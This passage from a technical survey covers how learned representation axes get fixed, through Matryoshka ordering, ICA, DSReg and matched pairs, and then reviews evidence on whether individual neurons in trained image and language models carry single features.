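and a penalty pushes the coordinates towards equal size and zero correlation, since the encoder could otherwise cancel the weights by rescaling its outputs. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1. The vector (1, 0) then has a similarity of 2 with itself, but after a rotation through 45 degrees it is (0.71, 0.71), whose similarity with itself is 1.5. A rotation leaves all similarities unchanged only if it mixes coordinates of equal importance. If all the importances differ, the optimal coordinates are unique up to sign, and the weights put them in order.

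Matryoshka training orders coordinates by applying the loss to nested groups of them. The original method (Kusupati et al., 2022) uses several groups, such as the first 8 coordinates, the first 16 and the first 32, so that users can shorten a representation without retraining the network. Rotating the first 8 coordinates among themselves still leaves every one of these losses unchanged. Full-prefix training prevents such rotations by applying the loss to the first coordinate alone, the first two, the first three and so on. Because one of the losses depends only on the first coordinate, mixing that coordinate with a less useful one raises the total loss.

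An ordered axis can still be a mixture of true factors. Suppose the positions of a cup and a knife, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Across a positive pair, each position has a correlation of 0.87 with its own later value and 0.03 with the other object's later value. The scaled sum, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, then has a correlation of 0.87 + 0.03 = 0.90 across the pair, and the scaled difference, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, has 0.87 − 0.03 = 0.84. Minimizing an alignment loss on every prefix of the outputs, while keeping the outputs uncorrelated with variance 1, would make the sum the first axis and the difference the second.

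Every training run would find these two axes, up to sign, but neither axis would give the position of a single object. If the sum and difference had equal correlations, nothing would favour one pair of axes over another, and separate runs could again find different axes.

### Independent component analysis after training

If an encoder has recovered the factors up to a linear map, standard ICA may be able to remove the mixing. Nelson and colleagues first whiten the representation, transforming it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. If the factors are independent, only an orthogonal transformation then remains to be undone. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, usually by making each one as non-Gaussian as possible.

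This works because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves are. Excess kurtosis, one measure of the difference, depends on how often a variable takes extreme values and is zero for a Gaussian. Two independent uniform factors each have an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two coordinates with an excess kurtosis of −0.6, so a search for the least Gaussian coordinates undoes the rotation.

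ICA cannot single out an angle for the two distributions that the exact recovery theorems assume, the round Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a sphere, because both look the same from every angle. The coordinates of a point on the sphere are not Gaussian, but they have the same distribution in every direction. On the clock, for example, the horizontal position of the hand has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, and so does its position along any other line through the centre.

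ICA is more likely to work with other distributions. For example, it should be able to undo the rotation in Zimmermann and colleagues' unbounded encoders, because the latent factors were independent and uniformly distributed in a box.

Nelson and colleagues prove two results about the procedure. The first concerns agreement between training runs. If their representations agree up to a linear map with an error of at most ε, then whitening and a well-converged ICA make them agree up to a signed permutation with an error of at most

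Kε + K′ε².

The constants K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representation and on the measure that ICA maximises. This theorem gives no guarantee about the true factors.

The second result does, but it concerns autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, rather than contrastive encoders. It assumes independent non-Gaussian factors, perfect reconstruction, and mixing and decoding functions that hardly distort small distances. ICA then approximately recovers the factors up to a signed permutation. A white square that slides across a black background satisfies the condition on the mixing function, because a small step always changes the same number of pixels. If the square can also grow, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, which distorts the distances and weakens the guarantee.

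ICA removed part of the mismatch between separately trained models. Nelson and colleagues compared it with the best rotation they could fit using matching inputs from both models. Of the improvement that this rotation gave over only reordering coordinates, ICA achieved 25% for two Pythia language models, 40% for two image classifiers, and 59% for two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image.

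They also tested ICA on images with known factors. A modularity score measures how far each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. Averaged over four datasets, it rose from 0.39 for an ordinary autoencoder to 0.65 after ICA, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE, a model designed to separate factors. The gain was large on Shapes3D (0.34 to 0.79) but small (0.42 to 0.44) on MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robot arm. The researchers used the true factors to select the best training settings, so these scores reflect favourable conditions.

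Their largest test used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes a cell, but images also differ between experiments for technical reasons, such as the microscope used. Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones and tested it on plates of cells not used in training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for three of the six genes. Guessing would score 0.5.

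| Gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

The last three columns contain the same information and differ only in their axes. The axes matter because the classifier consists of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. Across all six genes, ICA beat whitening alone by 0.004 to 0.025 and a random rotation by 0.023 to 0.043. ICA also concentrated the information about the altered genes in fewer coordinates. The true causes of variation in these images are unknown, so the experiment shows that ICA found more useful axes, but not that each axis is a biological or technical factor.

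### Factors that affect different pixels

DSReg, the method by Zheng and colleagues, uses the observations to fix the axes, so it can also work for Gaussian factors. They define a factor's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that the factor affects for at least some settings of the factors. A coordinate that mixes the positions of a cup and a knife affects the pixels around both, so DSReg searches for the rotation whose coordinates have the smallest total footprint.

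The table counts these effects for two factors and up to four pixels. A pixel counts twice if both coordinates affect it.

| Pixels affected by factor 1 | Pixels affected by factor 2 | Effects with the true axes | Effects after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the third row, factor 2 might be the lighting, which changes every pixel. Several earlier theorems exclude this case because they require that no footprint lie inside another. Zheng and colleagues require only that no two footprints be identical, a condition they call structural diversity. In the last row, the count is the same before and after the rotation, so the count gives no information about the axes.

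The count can be computed without knowing the true factors. Suppose the encoder returns Qz and DSReg applies a further rotation R. The new coordinates are z̃ = RQz, so z = QᵀRᵀz̃. If D(z) is the matrix of derivatives ∂x/∂z, the chain rule gives

∂x/∂z̃ = D(z)QᵀRᵀ.

DSReg estimates the left-hand side from observations and representations, and chooses R to make as many of its entries as possible zero everywhere.

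The theorem needs a second condition, because effects can cancel. Suppose three sensors measure z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ and z₁. The two factors have different footprints and five effects in total. Their scaled sum affects only the first and third sensors, and their scaled difference only the second and third, for a total of four effects, so DSReg would choose the wrong axes. Zheng and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that no fixed weighted sum of a pixel's non-zero derivatives be zero everywhere. The first sensor violates this condition because both of its derivatives always equal 1, so their difference is always zero. Nonlinear effects usually satisfy it because their derivatives vary in different ways.

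Under these two conditions, every rotation that minimises the count recovers the factors up to a signed permutation. The proof compares any mixed solution with an unmixed one:

1. Without cancellation, a coordinate that mixes several factors affects every pixel that any of them affects. Its footprint is the union of theirs.
2. The matrix RQ is invertible, so we can assign to each coordinate a different factor that it contains.
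3. Replacing each coordinate by its assigned factor cannot increase the count, because that factor's footprint is part of the union.
4. If the count stayed the same, each union would equal the footprint of the assigned factor. Take a mixed factor whose footprint contains no other mixed factor's footprint as a smaller part. The coordinate assigned to it also contains a second factor, whose footprint would have to lie inside the first. The two footprints would then be identical, which contradicts structural diversity.

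In practice, DSReg estimates the derivatives by linear regression on groups of neighbouring representations. It replaces the count with the sum of the derivatives' absolute values, which is easier to minimise. This sum can be lowest at a slightly mixed rotation even when the exact count is not. The method needs no decoder or labels, and it can use a pretrained encoder.

Zheng and colleagues first applied random rotations to simulated Gaussian factors. FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, left MCC almost unchanged (0.65 before, 0.64 after), as expected from the Gaussian's symmetry. DSReg raised MCC to 0.90. They then trained LeJEPA encoders on images.

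| Images | Factors | R² | MCC before DSReg | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured parts that vary in brightness | 8 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Coloured objects, each moving in its own lane | 8 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 3D Shapes, with Gaussian factors | 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

DSReg leaves R² unchanged, and its MCC cannot exceed the square root of R², which is about 0.96 for the first two datasets and 0.93 for the third. It came close to this limit on all three. On dSprites, a set of simple moving shapes, the encoder had an R² of only about 0.53 and DSReg reached an MCC of 0.60, so a good rotation cannot make up for poor linear recovery.

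Other tests examined the two conditions. DSReg failed to separate two factors with identical footprints, but it still separated that pair from all the others. When every effect was linear, it returned a rotation that mixed the factors. MCC rose above 0.9 once nonlinear effects made up about 10% of each observed variable.

The method also worked with many factors, although less accurately. In a simulated world, MCC fell from 0.85 with 128 factors to 0.82 with 2,048. Each local regression needs more neighbours than coordinates, and Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.5 times as many. With too few neighbours and many factors, DSReg did no better than a random rotation.

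All of these images are simulated or rendered, and their factors tend to affect separate regions. Natural scenes may not satisfy structural diversity. If a cup and a knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both can affect every pixel, so their footprints are identical and the theorem does not apply. DSReg might still separate them, because they affect different pixels in any one image and the sum of absolute derivatives reflects this.

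### Pairs that keep some factors fixed

In SplitJEPA, Hua and colleagues use matched pairs that share content but differ in style. These pairs separate the content block from the style block but leave an unknown rotation inside each.

They tested this separation on simulated data, using the same trained encoder for every method. Without matched pairs, the coordinates meant for content predicted it with an R² of 0.96. The original encoder had already separated the blocks fairly well, though its results varied between runs. Matched pairs raised the R² from 0.96 to 0.998, while randomly shuffled pairs lowered it to 0.71.

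They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube to a goal. The table shows how often the cube ended within 10 centimetres of the goal.

| Input to the controller | Usual camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 67.3% | 25.0% |
| SplitJEPA, content only | 99.3% | 71.5% |
| SplitJEPA, content and style | 99.3% | 75.3% |

Training on matched pairs seems to help the controller cope with a changed camera, because success fell when the researchers removed the term that makes the content coordinates agree. Discarding style cannot explain the improvement. A controller that uses only content should ignore a change of camera if the camera belongs to style, but a controller that also received the style coordinates did just as well.

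Matched pairs could also fix every axis. If a block contains only one factor, an orthogonal transformation within it can only keep or reverse that factor's sign. An engineer could collect a separate set of pairs for each factor, holding that factor fixed within each pair while all the others vary in every direction. For each set, one coordinate would have to agree within every pair, so it could depend only on the fixed factor. However, the engineer would have to know the factors in advance and be able to hold each one fixed.

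## Whether neurons in trained networks carry single factors

Most encoders in use have no mechanism that fixes their axes, so only measurement can show whether their neurons carry single factors. The answer may differ between the output embedding and the hidden layers. The recovery theorem does not determine the rotation of the output embedding, but in the hidden layers a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which singles out axes.

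### Why hidden layers have axes

If an encoder ends in a linear layer, changing that layer's weights can produce any rotation of the output. A hidden vector passes through a nonlinearity before it reaches the next layer, and the earlier example of (1, −1) showed that rotating it before a ReLU and back afterwards changes the result. Swapping its two entries before the ReLU and back afterwards leaves the result at (1, 0), because the swap gives (−1, 1), the ReLU turns that into (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0).

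*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) describes the general pattern of weight changes that preserve the output of a network W₂η(W₁x), where η acts on each hidden neuron separately. Reordering the neurons preserves the output if the columns of W₂ are reordered to match. With a ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. An arbitrary invertible matrix can replace the reordering only if η is linear.

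A nonlinearity can help neurons carry single factors but doesn't guarantee that they will, and some nonlinearities seem to help more than others. In 2022 Anthropic trained language models with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share of the layer, suppressing all but the strongest neurons. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. SoLU may also have made some other features harder to find, according to the same summary.

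A transformer's blocks exchange information through a shared vector, the residual stream, which they read and write with linear maps. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes how rotating the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged if the weight matrices around it rotate too. Each block also contains a small network called an MLP, whose hidden neurons can't be rotated freely in this way because they apply a nonlinearity.

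### What the optimizer adds

The optimizer can single out axes even where the architecture does not. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring signs, gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam moves equally far along both. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.4, 2.8). Gradient descent still takes the same step, but Adam now moves equally far along both new axes, which in the original coordinates is a step entirely along the first axis.

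*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured how much this matters when the task is to fit a matrix. Random rotations of the latent coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs had no effect beyond rounding error, and gradient descent gave the same solution in every case. But the rotations did not systematically change how well Adam recovered its target, with an average difference of −0.008 ± 0.017 over twelve problems. The starting weights favoured no direction, so no set of axes could be best for Adam on average.

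Adam's sensitivity to axes is therefore no reason to expect it to align them with latent factors. That sensitivity does affect what a network learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) found that rotating the parameters can change the kind of decision boundary Adam produces, and proposed a change of coordinates that removes the effect. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* found that, in a convolutional network and two small transformers, the directions of curvature in the loss lined up with individual weights more closely than random directions would. But these are directions among the weights, so they are little evidence of what any neuron represents.

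### Neurons in CLIP and other image encoders

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) provides the best-known evidence from a contrastively trained model. It examines CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and reports neurons in the image encoder that responded to one concept in very different forms. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

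That neuron is in a hidden layer of a convolutional version of CLIP, after a ReLU, whereas the contrastive loss compares embeddings produced by a later linear map. The finding is therefore compatible with an arbitrary rotation of the embedding, and with Wang and colleagues' observation that single SimCLR outputs respond to both deer and aeroplanes. Single-concept neurons do exist in CLIP, but a few striking examples cannot show how common they are.

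Much of the newer work on such encoders examines sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, write the assumption behind them as

ψ(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ.

Here ψ(x) is a layer's activation vector, Dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ(x) is the feature's strength. Strengths are never negative, and on any one input most of them are zero. A sparse autoencoder learns to compute the strengths from ψ(x) and to reconstruct ψ(x) from them. It usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, and the features' directions need not align with the neurons' axes.

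*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on pencil sketches and artistic renditions. The features remained useful on these images, and some responded to groups of classes within one broader concept. Goh and colleagues saw something similar in neurons, but these features are directions that a second model had to find.

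Scoring how well a feature sticks to one concept is also hard. A common score passes the images that activate the feature through a separate encoder and measures how similar the outputs are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) applied this score to sparse autoencoders for CLIP, BLIP2 and the image-only encoder DINOv3. The score depended strongly on the choice of separate encoder, and was inflated for encoders whose outputs crowd into a narrow range of directions. For example, if two random images have an average similarity of 0.6 under one encoder and 0.1 under another, a feature that fired at random would score about 0.6 with the first and 0.1 with the second. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar random images are under the same encoder.

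### How superposition differs from rotation

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to several features.

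A rotation also makes neurons respond to several things, but the inverse rotation undoes it exactly. Superposition is harder to undo. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), D₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

We can try to read each feature by taking the dot product of the layer's vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

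| Active features, each with strength 1 | Layer's vector | Strengths read out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active and too weak when two are. It is useless when all three are active, because the vector is then the same as when no feature is active. No rotation helps, because two axes can hold at most two features. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

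Elhage and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with small networks that had to compress many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one version, 400 features shared 30 neurons (Astral Codex Ten, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). When every feature was always active, the networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions. When features were active less often, the networks represented more of them. The compressed layer in the basic model had no nonlinearity, so the features in superposition there could also rotate freely. With a ReLU on the hidden neurons, some neurons carried one feature and others carried several.

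The recovery theorems do not cover superposition, because they assume the encoder has at least as many outputs as there are factors. Their factors are also not sparse, since an object, for example, always has a position. Klindt and colleagues' encoder dropped some dimensions of the factors when it had too few outputs, much as the toy networks did with features that were always active.

Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes of polysemanticity, including the rotated case, in which the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons.

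Training a sparse autoencoder also does not establish which features are really there. Erdogan and Lucic tested several kinds on artificial data with rotational symmetry, where they knew the true features. The layer had 16 dimensions and held between 8 and 32 features. As the number of features grew, their own method recovered the true directions better than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. A good reconstruction can therefore come from the wrong directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that training shows that a sparse description exists, but not that it is the only one.

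### The dispute over language-model neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the case for superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the early examples. In one example, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to be stored among neurons for dogs. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car feature from that mixture, and Cammarata says that none do. He now explains the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector of a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

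Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things as superposition would predict.

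For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one function each, although a linear probe or a correlation treats the neuron as a single variable.

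Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls this natural growth, but a stricter judge could count two functions. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and critics quoted in the news report were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University described it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

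A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported more systematic tests of MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because even a vague description could be enough. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

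The sparsity figure does not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have cleaner neurons, but tracing a single prediction in them requires reading more neurons.

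An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what this contribution means, as well as what activates the neuron. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

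This is a narrower claim than that each neuron carries one factor. When the "John" neuron's activation is high, we know what it adds but not whether the text concerns passwords or scripture. A neuron could also mean two things on different occasions without ever contributing both at once. Single neurons still proved useful in a follow-up paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), where selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

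Some of the disagreement is over how strong an activation must be to count. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as easy to tell apart by their strongest activations as transcoder features were. When activations were sampled from the whole range, neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart than transcoder features.

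They also looked for features that respond to a single two-word phrase. For 75.6% of the 1,500 phrases tested, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase, while the best neuron's almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. Superposition predicts this pattern for features too fine-grained to have their own neurons.

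However, when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear correction of the MLP's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the MLP's output was less accurate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, similarly found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

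These results make it unlikely that the MLP neurons are randomly rotated relative to the factors, because then even the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly would have almost nothing in common. But the studies in this dispute all examined hidden-layer neurons in language models or image classifiers, and none measured the output embedding of a contrastive encoder.

### Whether the same feature lands in the same neuron

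In an ordinary network, the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature. Two runs may learn nearly the same features in a different order, as Bürgin and colleagues explain, because reordering hidden neurons costs nothing. They asked whether a change to the architecture could make the order consistent. In place of a trainable weight matrix W, each layer used

F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. F and D stay fixed during training and are the same in every run. D can, for example, block some of a neuron's inputs, while F gives each neuron its own constant weights.

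To test this, they trained pairs of classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and correlated the neurons of one with those of the other. When the weights in F were large, pairing neurons by number gave correlations almost as high as the best possible matching. Blocking inputs alone did not have this effect, although in theory it gives every neuron a different role. Real data vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs, so a blocked pixel can usually be inferred from the neuron's other inputs.

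Consistency between runs also depended on the data. Bürgin and colleagues averaged the weights of two runs without first matching their neurons. If the same features are in the same neurons in both runs, the averaged network should still work. Accuracy on artificial data fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two dimensions, by 15.7 with eight and by 6.1 with 32. With few dimensions, many neurons can easily trade roles. One drawback of large fixed weights is that they restrict which features the network can easily learn.

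Without such changes, researchers have to search for each neuron's counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2024 for GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes their score as a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another run, minus its highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons from that run. A positive score means that the other run's axes match the neuron better than arbitrary axes do. GPT2-medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, but this may not mean that its neurons are less consistent. A larger model has more rotated neurons to choose from, which can increase the subtracted term.

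Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network also do not learn entirely the same features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when there were 512 features, but only 54.5% did when there were 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a sparse autoencoder with 15 features and cites about 30% for large ones. The unmatched features may still concentrate in lower-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites evidence for this, and the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the same pattern. It resembles block-orthogonal recovery, where the block is fixed but the axes inside it are not.

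Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that do recur often correspond to single neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the later layers of most models they tested, neuron features made up around half of all feature activations, but they were rare in early layers. The table shows how many features of each kind had a close match in a transcoder trained from another seed. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

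| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features with a match | Other features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features are therefore much more reproducible than the others. The paper makes the stronger claim that only neuron features recur, but in its largest transcoder, slightly more than half of the matched features were not neuron features. Both transcoders in each comparison also approximate the same trained network. Their agreement is good evidence that this network's MLP has axes of its own, but it does not show that a second network trained from scratch would have the same neurons.
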